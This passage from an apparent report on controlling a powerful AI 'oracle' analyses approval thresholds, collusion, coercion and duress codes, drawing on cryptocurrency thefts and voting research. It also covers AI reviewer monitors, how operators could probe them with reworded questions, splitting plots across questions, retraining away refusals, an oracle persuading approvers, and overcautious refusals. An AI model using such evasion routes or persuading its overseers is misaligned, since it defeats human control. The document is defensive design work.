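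Auditors get overloaded too. The FBI's internal audit office, set up in 2020, has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, according to the inspector general. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI would merge it into another division and abolish the job of its head. The office had also been reviewing the same searches as the Justice Department. The inspector general thought this could be unnecessary duplication and that the office should complement the department's work instead. For an oracle, this suggests having one team read individual questions and another read whole projects.

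### Approvers and the oracle's powers of persuasion

If an operator asks an oracle for help with the approval paperwork, the oracle could use its skill at persuasion on the approvers without planning to.

The FBI's written reasons are useful partly because someone without a good reason has to make one up. An oracle could write a convincing purpose for any question in seconds, with references and tailored to the approver, so approvers should give little weight to how well a request is written. The gate could limit requests to a few lines and require facts that the approver can check elsewhere, such as a contract number or the name of a colleague at the hospital who asked for the work. Checking them takes longer than five minutes, so this is realistic only for the risky tier.

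Approvers who read answers before release are exposed to more of the oracle's writing, and a long answer may persuade them that an alarming part of it is safe. This could happen even if the oracle is not trying to deceive anyone, because training that rewards answers people like also tends to produce answers people find convincing. Two approvers who read the same text may be persuaded by the same argument, so the second signature adds less protection than it seems to.

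Approvers may judge an answer better if, before opening it, they write down what would make them refuse it. It could also help if a technician removed the explanations and showed one approver only the answer's instructions, quantities and names. Approvers who don't understand a passage should ask a human specialist instead of the oracle, since a conversation gives the oracle more chances to persuade them. If the specialist doesn't understand the passage either, the safest course is to withhold the answer. Approvers will do that consistently only if their employer doesn't count refusals against them.

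### A second AI as reviewer

A separate AI could read all 10,000 questions a day and compare each with everything anyone had asked before, which no group of human approvers could do. This is the most promising way to catch plans split across many questions. Forethought similarly recommends that multiple AI-assisted humans monitor the defensive use of powerful cyber abilities.

A reviewer has to be capable enough to judge the question. Wybitul describes a trade-off in today's filters, which must be small to be fast and may then be too weak to detect what a more capable model has hidden in its text. A reviewer for an oracle would have the same weakness, and the gap in ability might be much larger. Wybitul proposes to close this gap by building the check into the model. During training, a small module would learn the dangerous knowledge of one field, such as virology, and the model would have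 to switch that module on to answer a question about it. The check would detect when the module was on. This has the advantage of giving the check as much knowledge as the model, but the proposal is still theoretical, and nobody has shown that it works in large models. It would also make the check depend on the oracle being checked and on the engineers who trained it.

A human approver who relies on a separate AI reviewer is also vulnerable to its mistakes. After a year in which every warning came from the reviewer, people will read the questions it didn't flag less carefully, or not at all. If all the approvers use the same reviewer, they share its blind spots. An operator who obtains a copy of it could also try different wordings in private until one passed.

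The owner can limit the damage by letting the reviewer raise objections but never grant approval. A mistaken objection then causes some delay, and if the reviewer misses a problem, the human approvers still have to decide. The reviewer should run on machines the operators can't reach, and the gate should log every question the reviewer flags, including those the operator then withdraws. The human approvers should record their own decisions before they see the reviewer's opinion.

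## Shared failures and collusion among approvers

A 3-of-5 rule can tolerate two bad approvers and fails only if a third goes wrong at the same time. The chance of that is very small if approvers fail independently, but much larger if they all rely on the same thing or collude.

### The arithmetic of five holders

Call a holder compromised if a harmful question would get that holder's approval, whether because someone has deceived or bribed them or because someone has stolen their key. Suppose each of n holders is compromised with probability p, independently of the others. For any particular group of k holders, the chance that they are all compromised and the rest are not is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The number of such groups is C(n, k), which is 10 for groups of three among five people. A wrongful approval becomes possible when at least t holders are compromised, so its probability W is the sum of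 these cases:

W = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from t to n

A higher threshold also makes it more likely that too few holders are available to approve anything. If each holder is absent with probability a, the gate stays shut whenever more than n − t of them are absent. The probability L of this lock-out is:

L = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − t + 1 to n

In an example with invented figures, each of five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being absent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, W is the probability that at least three are compromised, which is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.116%. L is the probability that at least three are absent, which is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%.

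A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats all five holders at once. If it has probability c, the probability of wrongful approval rises from W to c + (1 − c)W. With a 1% chance of such a failure, this is 0.01 + 0.99W.

| Threshold | Wrongful approval, separate failures only | Wrongful approval, with a 1% shared failure | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.26% | 3.2% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.116% | 1.11% | 0.86% |
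| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.00% | 8.1% |

If approvers fail independently, raising the threshold from three to four makes wrongful approval almost 40 times rarer. With the shared failure, the higher threshold cuts that risk by only about a tenth, while making lock-outs more than nine times as common. Lock-outs would then hold up 8.1% of requests, about one in twelve, for lack of approvers, and the operators would soon ask for a way around the gate.

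Under the 3-of-5 rule, the shared event accounts for about nine-tenths of the total risk. It would have to be rarer than one in 860 before separate failures became the greater danger. An owner with a working 3-of-5 rule should therefore usually spend money on making shared failures rarer before adding approvers. Letting any single approver block a question helps against separate failures, because the honest approvers can object, but it doesn't help when the same event has deceived them too.

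### Thefts from accounts with several keyholders

Cryptocurrency firms have for years used t-of-n rules to guard large sums against determined thieves. Their multi-signature accounts pay out only when enough keyholders sign. The known thefts show how such rules fail but not how often, because successful thefts make the news and foiled ones mostly don't.

Ronin is a blockchain, or shared public ledger, that serves the video game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Ronin's *Community Alert* reports that on 23 March 2022 an attacker used stolen keys to take 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and 25.5 million of a dollar-based one. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran the fifth that the attacker used. Control of the keys let the attacker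 approve the withdrawals without persuading anybody that they were proper. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user complained that he couldn't withdraw his money.

An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis should still have needed a fifth signature, from Axie DAO. Halborn, a security firm, explains that in November 2021 Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a heavy load of transactions. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission, so breaking into Sky Mavis was enough to get all five signatures.

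If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, as before, the chance of losing five of nine separately held keys is about one in 30,000. But Sky Mavis held four of the keys, so an attacker who compromised the company needed only one of the other five validators, which raises the chance to about 1.1%. With the forgotten permission, compromising Sky Mavis was enough, so the chance was 5%, even though the formal rule was still 5-of-9.

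In the next case, the signers did look before signing. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 while moving funds from a cold (offline) wallet to a warm (online) one. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* puts the threshold at three or more signers, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says they were Bybit employees. They believed they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the transaction gave the thief control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said the real transaction had been masked, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

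Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that the signers all used the same web page to sign, and that the attackers had altered it. An outside supplier, Safe, provided the page. Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, traced the problem to a Safe developer's computer, as reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The failure therefore started with someone who held none of the keys, and adding more signers who used the same page would have made no difference.

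Drift, another exchange, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026 under a weaker rule. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, and any two members could approve a change. BlockSec (2026) concludes that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of them to sign harmful changes in advance, and that these approvals did not expire. The members presumably thought they were signing something ordinary, but Drift did not say in its first account, summarized in Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, what the attacker had told them. When approvals never expire, an attacker can combine separate failures more easily, for example by deceiving one person in March and another a week later. This is another reason to limit how long an approval stays valid.

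Very high thresholds have failed too. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. Its signing key is split among 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in signing, and the group changes the key every three days. Yet the thief's transaction carried a valid signature. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least 100 being compromised at once would be about 10⁻⁹¹, so the thief can't plausibly have compromised them separately. Chainflip said it had found how the key was exposed, but did not publish the explanation.

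The largest theft of 2026 was bigger than all of these together. On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers reached the systems that sign withdrawals, and apparently no person had to approve the transfers, so the theft did not test human approvers. IBTimes UK's *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack May Have Started With One Engineer's Laptop* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, but thieves don't need to see the keys if the machine that holds them signs whatever they submit.

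The Binance case is still useful for the arithmetic because one compromise led to the next. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarizes the company's first report. In June attackers compromised the computer of an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they deceived a second employee, and in October they used his computer to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. If the people who approve an oracle's questions share an office network, then once one of them is compromised, the chance that a second is too may be far higher than 5%.

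The attackers were also probably related. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blames North Korea for the Binance theft and ties it to the group behind the Bybit theft. North Korea denies the Binance charge. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid linked the same group to the Drift theft. Blockaid also found that misuse of privileged keys accounted for close to three-quarters of the money stolen in the first half of 2026, although flaws in code caused nearly four out of five attacks. Formulas that treat keyholders' failures as independent are unreliable when one attacker spends months targeting the same set of keyholders.

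### Counting what approvers share

These cases suggest counting how many approvers depend on each thing they share. If the number reaches the threshold, the compromise or failure of that one thing can defeat the rule, however many approvers there are. At Ronin, Sky Mavis's own four keys were too few to meet the threshold until the forgotten permission added to them. At Bybit, enough signers relied on the same signing page to meet the threshold from the start.

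For an oracle, the list would include the signing software, the network, the maker of the approvers' devices and their employer. Five approvers could use signing software from three suppliers, split two, two and one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no single compromised supplier could then produce a wrongful approval on its own. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised, the total risk falls from 1.11% with one supplier to about 0.44% with three, even though the chance that at least one supplier is compromised almost triples.

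This costs more, and the approvers' technicians would have three programs to maintain instead of one. Using different software also can't prevent a convincing lie in the operator's statement of purpose from misleading all the approvers, since they all read the same statement. They can detect such a lie only by using facts from outside the request.

### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a site less secure. He gives three reasons, and each applies to approvers.

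Adding guards can cause a common-mode error, in which a failure in one part brings down the others. For example, a new guard might let thieves in. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, and a larger team would have given more people the chance to do so. Approvers who can only sign are less dangerous than armed guards, because a lone traitor can't reach the threshold. But any approver who reads answers before release can leak them alone. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the risk of a leak is 5% with one reader, about 14% with three and about 40% with ten. Adding readers lowers the chance of a wrongful release but raises the chance of a leak, so an owner should keep the group that reads answers much smaller than the group that approves questions.

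Sagan's second reason, social shirking, is that people do less when they think others will do it. Suppose an approver working alone spots 80% of harmful questions. Two equally careful approvers working independently would catch 96% if either can refuse. If each relies on the other and spots only half, the pair catches 75%, which is worse than one careful person. In this example, two approvers beat one only if each still spots more than about 55%. The crews at Minot, who each assumed that somebody else had checked the missiles, were probably well below any such threshold.

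The third is overcompensation. People who feel protected take greater risks, and the managers who hired the extra guards may do the same. If a panel knows that three approvers will see every question, it might let through a broad or dubious project that it would otherwise have refused. The approvers might in turn trust the project too much because they know a panel has examined it.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and added guards one at a time. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode error worse. Overcompensation alone did not make it backfire. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so this is evidence that Sagan's reasoning is internally consistent, but weak evidence about real guards.

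Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, thought the argument proved less than it might seem to. His paper *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* adds other harmful effects, such as guards no longer believing that they are valued members of a team, and cites interviews suggesting that some American plants had seen such effects since 2001. But Bunn says all this shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. That seems right for approvers too. Going from one approver to two is almost certainly worthwhile, because the second can catch the first's mistakes or refuse a bribe that the first accepts, but the benefit of going from five to ten is much more doubtful.

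### What no threshold can stop

Nobody has shown that any keyholder in the thefts above was dishonest. In collusion, by contrast, enough approvers to meet the threshold willingly agree to misuse the oracle. If they agree because of threats, that is coercion, which calls for other remedies.

No t-of-n scheme can stop t holders who collude. The gate opens when it receives valid approvals from t holders, and conspirators can send exactly the messages that honest approvers would send. Better cryptography can't change this, since the conspirators' signatures are genuine. The owner can raise t, add a right of veto so that conspirators must also win over or deceive the other holders, or make it harder for conspirators to find each other and more likely that someone catches them.

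Raising the threshold protects better against bribery than against shared failures, because a briber has to approach more people, any of whom might report it. Suppose each approver has a 30% chance of doing so. A briber who needs one approver goes unreported 70% of the time, one who needs three 34% of the time, and one who needs five 17% of the time. The approvers' decisions aren't independent here either, because a clever briber approaches friends first. An operator who also appoints the approvers can avoid the risk of being reported altogether by choosing people who will cooperate.

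### Experiments on dishonesty in pairs

Laboratory experiments suggest that a second person can make dishonesty easier. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people play 20 rounds of a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that number of euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

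Honest players would match about one time in six, but the pairs reported matches in about four rounds out of five. That was 48% more often than people who rolled and reported both numbers alone, and almost twice as often as when a lie benefited only the other player. Without any discussion between them, the second player could create a match by lying, and the first could help by reporting a six whatever the die showed.

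For approvers, the most important result is that matches became less common when the researchers changed the payments so that the players no longer gained equally. It made almost no difference whose incentives had changed, so having one approver in a pair with nothing to gain may be enough to reduce collusion.

Other experiments, including Anna Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch's *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?* (2019), have tested the four-eyes rule directly with people who can take bribes. Jan Schickora's earlier *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) used a standard bribery game, in which one player can offer money for a favourable decision that harms others. Some of the players who received offers decided alone and others decided in pairs. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals. In their messages to each other, arguments about making money crowded out arguments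 about the people who would be harmed.

Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) similarly found in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* that people lied more after talking as a group, even when they did not share in one another's winnings. The groups came up with more arguments for lying than for honesty, and their members came to think honesty mattered less. This strengthens the case for hiding approvers' decisions from one another, and suggests that they also shouldn't discuss a question before deciding.

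All of these experiments involved small sums and players who had no professional duty to refuse. In the dice game, the money came from the researchers' budget. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a review by Leib, Köbis and colleagues covering more than 80,000 decisions, found less joint lying when it harmed a third party. Most approvers would surely hesitate longer to help with a coup than to lie for six euros, but a plotter could offer them far more and make the request sound less serious than it was. The review also found that people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased as the task went on. Approvers who had bent the rules for a colleague might later find it hard to refuse a worse request.

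### Remedies against collusion

**Opposed interests.** The owner could choose approvers whose interests conflict. A regulator, a rival company and a staff representative would have trouble agreeing on a plot, since a plan that enriched one would probably hurt another. The dice experiment partly supports this, because unequal rewards reduced lying but did not end it. These approvers also have separate employers and networks, which reduces shared failures.

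A rival acting as an approver has reasons to refuse honest questions, and would learn the owner's plans by reading them. The owner could show the rival only questions in the risky tier, and record refusals so that an auditor can look for obstruction. Rivals can also start to collude. Competing companies form cartels, and competing politicians sometimes share out power.

**Random selection.** If the gate picks the approvers for each question at random, a briber doesn't know in advance whom to pay. Suppose the gate picks three people from a pool of 20, and all three must sign. If a briber has bribed three people, the chance that the gate picks those three is 1 in 1,140. For a roughly even chance of success, the briber would have to bribe 16 of the 20.

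But a patient plotter could resubmit the same question 300 times, with about a 23% chance of drawing the right three approvers at least once. A logged refusal must therefore bind whichever approvers are drawn next. The operator must also have no control over the lottery, which outside witnesses could ensure by each contributing a random number. Since approvers need to see a project's questions together, the gate might draw one set of approvers for each project and keep them until it ends. A briber would then know whom to approach, though only after the project has started.

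Regularly replacing approvers gives them less time to build relationships in which they trade favours. In Klaus Abbink's experiment, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), players paid smaller bribes, and bribery led to fewer bad decisions, when partners changed every round than when pairs stayed together. For an oracle, the drawbacks are that new approvers know less about the work and departing ones leave knowing any dangerous answers they have read. Rotation also doesn't necessarily end an attacker's access. Drift replaced a member of its Security Council on 27 March, and by 30 March the attackers again had access to two of the five signers.

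A reward could let an approver earn more by reporting an improper offer than by accepting it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar reward, with immunity for the first conspirator to come forward, would give each member of a plot a reason to distrust the others and might deter the briber from making the offer.

A reward for reporting a plot can be large enough to outbid a trader who wants to cheat the market, but not a plotter who offers a ministry in the next government and has to deliver it only if the plot succeeds. Large rewards would also tempt some approvers to invent plots, or to draw a colleague into one and then report it. Payment should therefore depend on evidence such as a recorded offer, and come from a body that the operator doesn't fund.

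Separate signatures identify who approved a question, but not who decrypted an answer at home. Holders could even pool their shares of the decryption key and sell it, and in an ordinary scheme no one could tell from the key whose shares were used. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) presents a system for identifying at least some of the holders who built a decryption program from pooled shares. Anyone who obtains the program can do this by testing it on specially prepared messages, without seeing how it works inside.

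Investigators must first find the program, however. Conspirators who decrypt a single answer and pass on the text leave them nothing to test, since the text is the same whichever shares unlocked it. The gate could give each approver who reads an answer a copy with slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy would identify its reader. But two readers could compare their copies and remove the differences.

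## Coercion of approvers

Rewards for informers and random selection work on approvers who might be tempted, but they do little for an honest approver who is threatened. Coercion means getting an approver's consent by threat, order or legal compulsion. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists conditions for coercion that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969, and they fit approvers well: someone threatens to do something if the approver refuses, the threat makes refusing much worse than consenting, and the person makes the threat to get the consent.

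Unlike coercion, a bribe makes consenting more attractive without making refusing any worse. Unlike a deceived approver, who thinks the question is harmless, a coerced approver knows she ought to refuse and would raise the alarm if she could do so unnoticed. Several remedies therefore give her a secret way to raise it, which would be useless against colluders, who don't want to.

Under Nozick's conditions, an approver who consents because she fears for her job has not been coerced if nobody has threatened her. A judge's threat to jail her for contempt does qualify as coercion, however good the judge's reasons. No approval system could distinguish a justified order from an unjustified one, so the remedies that protect approvers from criminals can also obstruct courts.

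### Criminals, employers and states

Suppose two men enter an approver's home at night and threaten to hurt her family unless she approves a question to the AI about a bank's payment software. They are in a hurry because a neighbour might call the police. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), call such a coercer non-persistent. Their example is a robber who forces someone to withdraw money from a cash machine and must then escape.

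An employer can also coerce an approver. A chief executive might remark that her refusals are costing the company money and that her contract comes up for renewal in May. This threat is milder than the intruders', but he can keep it up for years, and she would have trouble proving that he made it. A military commander may not need to threaten, since soldiers already expect to be punished for disobeying orders.

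A state can use the law to coerce an approver. *On Deniability and Duress*, an essay hosted by MIT, discusses *Minnesota v. Diamond*, in which a court held that police may take a fingerprint that a suspect uses for access control. The court reasoned that a fingerprint resembles a blood or handwriting sample, so taking it does not violate the suspect's constitutional right not to incriminate himself. If an approver's signing device opens with a fingerprint, the state might be able to use the device without her cooperation. A memorized code is probably safer, since the police would need her to reveal it and she could choose to go to jail instead. She can also contest a legal order in court, though a secret order may forbid her to tell anyone about it.

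### Power over enough approvers

A threshold is a good defence against coercion by a gang. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the gang must control three people, probably in three different homes, before the first approval expires. If one of the three gets a message out, the plan fails.

A threshold fails when one authority has power over as many approvers as the threshold requires, because threatening more people then takes the coercer almost no extra effort. The chief executive, for example, can threaten all five approvers in one meeting. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work since Nozick has explained coercion by how a threat changes the victim's situation. An oracle's owner would do better to list the possible coercers and count the approvers each could harm.

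If all five approvers work for one company, its chief executive has power over all of them. A higher threshold still helps a little, since the more people the executive threatens, the more likely one of them is to resign and talk to a journalist. If the approvers come from a regulator, a university, a trade union and two rival companies, no employer has power over more than one of them. The government might have power over several, because it can dismiss the regulator's official, cut the university's funding and prosecute any of them.

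If approval takes three of five approvers, and the five are split two, two and one among three countries, no government has legal power over enough of them to force an approval. No government can block a question either, because at least three approvers are abroad. But if any one approver can block a question by objecting, each government can veto it by pressing one of its own citizens, and a gang that wanted to stop the oracle would need only one hostage. Letting a single person object makes it harder to force a wrongful approval and easier to force a wrongful refusal, so it suits questions that can wait.

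Forethought also wants authority over AI to be spread across countries, and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent. Foreign approvers are still vulnerable if they travel to, or have relatives in, a country willing to coerce them. The country that hosts the oracle can also change the approval rule instead of coercing the approvers.

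### Duress codes

A duress code is a false password that appears to work normally but raises a silent alarm. Clark and Hengartner assume that the coercer knows how the system works and can watch his victim type, but doesn't know which code is genuine. He can make her log in repeatedly, or make her write down every code she knows and then choose among them himself.

In a common burglar alarm, the false code is the real one with its last two digits swapped. A burglar gains nothing by making the victim enter both codes, because the false one sets off an alarm. If he makes her write both down and picks one at random, he succeeds half the time. With nine false codes, he would succeed one time in ten.

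A robber at a cash machine, by contrast, wants money he can spend. Suppose the false code makes the machine pay out marked notes. The robber can force two withdrawals with different codes, and one batch of notes will be unmarked. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone enters two different codes within a set period, and keeping it locked for longer than the robber can safely stay. The account locks whichever code comes first, so the lock doesn't show him which code is real. The exception is a robber who knows that his victim has just used her real code, because any code that then locks the account must be false.

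Someone who coerces an approver, like the robber, needs only one genuine approval. The lock would therefore protect against intruders, but an employer could wait it out or use it to shut out an approver he dislikes. Against persistent coercers, Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words acting as a duress code. The victim would not run out of false passwords, because a dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10²² combinations. Most typing mistakes would produce a non-word, which the system would reject without raising an alarm.

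None of this helps if the coercer learns the real password, perhaps from a camera above the approver's desk, or forces her to reveal the information needed to reset it. In serious cases, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to creating and resetting passwords in person, somewhere free of coercion.

They also assume that whoever receives the alarm is not working with the coercer. The employer making the threats may own the oracle's gate, so the alarm has to reach someone else. Each approval could carry a mark meaning "free" or "forced", encrypted so that only the outside witnesses could read it. If an approval was marked "forced", the witnesses would call for help and refuse to remove their layer of encryption from the answer.

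The coercer would eventually notice that no answer had come. It is safer for the gate to report that the question is approved and waiting, as it would without coercion, than to send a false answer. Clark and Hengartner found no general way to make false data convincing, since a coercer who obtains two different versions knows that at least one is false. A convincing imitation of a superhuman oracle's answer would probably have to come from the oracle itself, and nobody should train it to deceive its users.

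### Consent that a coercer cannot check

Designers of online elections have a similar problem, because a voter at home has no polling booth to hide in. The standard solution comes from Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson's *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, which dates from 2005. It works as follows:

1. Each voter registers in private and receives a secret credential. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy beside the voter's name.
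2. A voter under threat hands over a fake credential, which looks just like a real one.
3. The coercer votes with the fake. The voter votes with the real credential over an anonymous channel.
4. The election officials compare the encrypted credentials on the ballots with those on the list, without learning whose they are, and discard ballots with fake ones.

Juels and colleagues define coercion-resistance with a game in which a coin flip decides whether the voter obeys the coercer or cheats, and the coercer has to guess which. A voting scheme is coercion-resistant if the coercer guesses at most negligibly better than someone who sees only the election result.

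The result alone can expose a voter in a small group. If a coercer has forbidden one person to vote and knows that the other hundred will all vote, a total of 101 votes shows that the person disobeyed. Juels and colleagues conclude that any scheme depends on "noise", meaning the coercer's uncertainty about what everyone else will do.

With only five approvers, there are few unrelated refusals to hide one approver's defiance. Suppose a plotter has bribed two of them and threatened a third, who is as likely to defy him as to obey. If she obeys, the gate still stays shut 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as another approver's objection. When it stays shut, the plotter can therefore be 95% sure that she defied him. If unrelated reasons stopped 30% of questions, he could still be 77% sure. Election officials can add invalid ballots to help hide a voter's defiance, but a gate that refused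 30% of harmless questions would drive honest users away. An approver can secretly make her consent invalid, but she can't hide this for long, so the alarm has to bring help before the answer is due.

The voting scheme also fails if the coercer interferes with registration, can tell who has voted, or watches the voter continuously. Other systems let a voter override a coerced vote later, but Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *E-Vote Your Conscience* that a coercer can supervise the voter until the election closes. Loki, a 2024 system, was designed to solve this without giving voters a secret credential. It recognized a coerced ballot by checking whether the person casting it knew which of the voter's earlier ballots had been cast freely. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) showed in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* that a coercer could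 guess this history. They also proved that in a large class of systems, including all the well-known designs, voters cannot resist last-minute coercion unless they have agreed on a secret with the authorities beforehand. Approvers should likewise receive their duress codes privately when they are appointed.

Even the 2005 scheme has a flaw in the step that removes invalid ballots. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024) identified it in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?* and found it in every system with the same general structure.

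People also make mistakes with fake credentials. Merino and colleagues ran a mock election with 150 people in a park near Boston and gave 120 of them both real and fake credentials. Of these, 96% understood what the fakes were for, but 10% voted with one by mistake. If approvers made this mistake as often, 27% of questions that needed three approvals would set off at least one accidental alarm. Trained staff would surely do better, but the people in the park weren't being threatened, as a coerced approver would be.

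### Hidden names, delays and new keys

**Concealed approvers.** Keeping the approvers' names secret protects them only from coercers who don't know whom to threaten. This may stop a foreign agent for a while, but an employer who pays the approvers can look them up. Once a coercer knows the names, secrecy can make matters worse, since fewer people would notice that an approver was in trouble.

**Random selection.** Drawing approvers at random for each question keeps a coercer from knowing in advance whom to threaten, and also makes bribery harder. If he learns the result of the draw, he can go straight to those approvers, so the gate should make the draw as late as possible. An employer doesn't need to know the result, because he can threaten the whole pool.

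**Waiting periods.** A delay between approval and release works even against a coercer who knows how it works, provided that he can't control his victims for the whole period. If the gate holds an answer for three days and any approver can withdraw consent meanwhile, intruders must keep several families captive for three days. Some criminals would give up, but others might plan a longer kidnapping, which is worse for the victims. An employer who pressures an approver can easily wait three days, but the delay gives the approver time to talk to a lawyer or the regulator.

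**Refreshed shares.** Replacing the key shares every month stops a coercer or thief who collects them slowly. But a coercer who knows the schedule can threaten everyone within the same month, and he can force a victim still under his control to hand over her new share. Refreshing is most useful after a victim is safe and has reported the coercion, because the others can then replace the shares before he obtains enough of them.

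According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, coercion is hard to prevent by technical means alone because it can happen outside the voting system. Approvers can likewise be coerced outside the authorization system. Police protection, a lawyer whom the employer doesn't pay, and a contract that the chief executive can't end would probably help them at least as much as better cryptography.

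### Named signers and hidden ones

An investigator can use a signature to find out who approved a harmful question, but a coercer can use the same signature to check whether his victim obeyed. Clark and Hengartner describe the same conflict in elections and leave it unsolved. A voter who distrusts the election server wants proof that it counted her real ballot and discarded the coerced one, but a coercer could demand to see that proof.

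*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) accepts imperfect protection from coercion in return for a count that ordinary people can understand and check. It argues that a large vote-buying operation inevitably becomes public, so the authorities can respond, but a coercer who needs only three of an oracle's approvers can work quietly. It also argues that perfect protection is already impossible because smartphones let voters prove how they voted. The same is true of an oracle, since a coercer standing behind an approver can see what she signs even if the log conceals it.

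Hiding approvers' names from coercers conflicts less with accountability than it seems to, because a coercer usually needs the names within hours, while an investigator can wait for months. Encrypted signatures that the court and regulator open only during a review therefore work well against intruders, who will be gone by then. They work less well against a chief executive, who will still be there when the names come out and could retaliate.

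The log should also treat approvals and refusals differently. An investigator mostly needs to know who approved a question, while a coercer punishes those who refused. When a refusal has blocked a question, there is no harmful answer to investigate, so the log could record that somebody refused and keep the name sealed permanently. The name would be unsealed only for an auditor checking whether a rival company's approver was obstructing honest work. With only five approvers, though, a determined employer may still guess who refused.

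The encrypted marks would also protect an approver who signed under threat. Anyone could claim afterwards to have been threatened, but a willing conspirator would not have made a mark that raised an alarm at the time.

### The oracle's refusal

An AI has no family, salary or liberty that someone could threaten. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with getting around a developer's security. It also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which the system alerts independent outsiders when someone asks it for help with a coup. These measures would still be in place if a head of state could coerce every approver. They would also restore the risk that a plotter runs with human advisers, who may refuse to help or tell others about the plot.

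But people can still deceive an AI that they can't frighten. A plotter can split his question into parts that look harmless, or claim to be preparing a military exercise. Forethought concedes that it may be fundamentally difficult to make AI systems reliably resist such tricks. If so, it wants developers to deploy them more cautiously.

The oracle could also refuse people it should help, such as an election commission that asks how someone could steal the next election so it can prevent that. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules would greatly reduce productivity, which would make the rules harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeker to remove.

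Somebody also has to interpret the rules in unclear cases, and Forethought finds a danger in each way of doing so. If the oracle follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer gains too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it uses its own judgement, someone may find a loophole. Training it to obey the law gives little protection against coercion by a government that can make its request legal by emergency decree. Forethought therefore wants separate rules against actions that are lawful but would make a coup easier.

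False alarms would be a serious problem too. If an oracle received 10,000 questions a day and wrongly raised the alarm over one in 10,000, outsiders would get about one false report of a plot a day. Each might reveal confidential work or cast suspicion on an innocent minister. An AI that writes to regulators unprompted is also no longer strictly an oracle. The oracle could instead attach a yes-or-no warning to its answer. The gate would send the witnesses only the number of the log entry, and the court and regulator would decide whether to open it. The oracle could still give a false warning, but it couldn't send a persuasive letter with it.

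The most serious objection is that whoever controls the oracle's training can remove its refusals. Forethought acknowledges that any further training could produce a model that ignores its original rules, and that technical staff often do such training for research. A coercer could therefore threaten the engineers instead of the approvers. Forethought suggests not creating guardrail-free models, dividing development among separate teams, and keeping a hash of the finished weights in several safe places to detect changes. An oracle's owner could also let the machine run only weights whose hash enough approvers had signed. But a coercer could then threaten the approvers into signing weights with the refusals removed.

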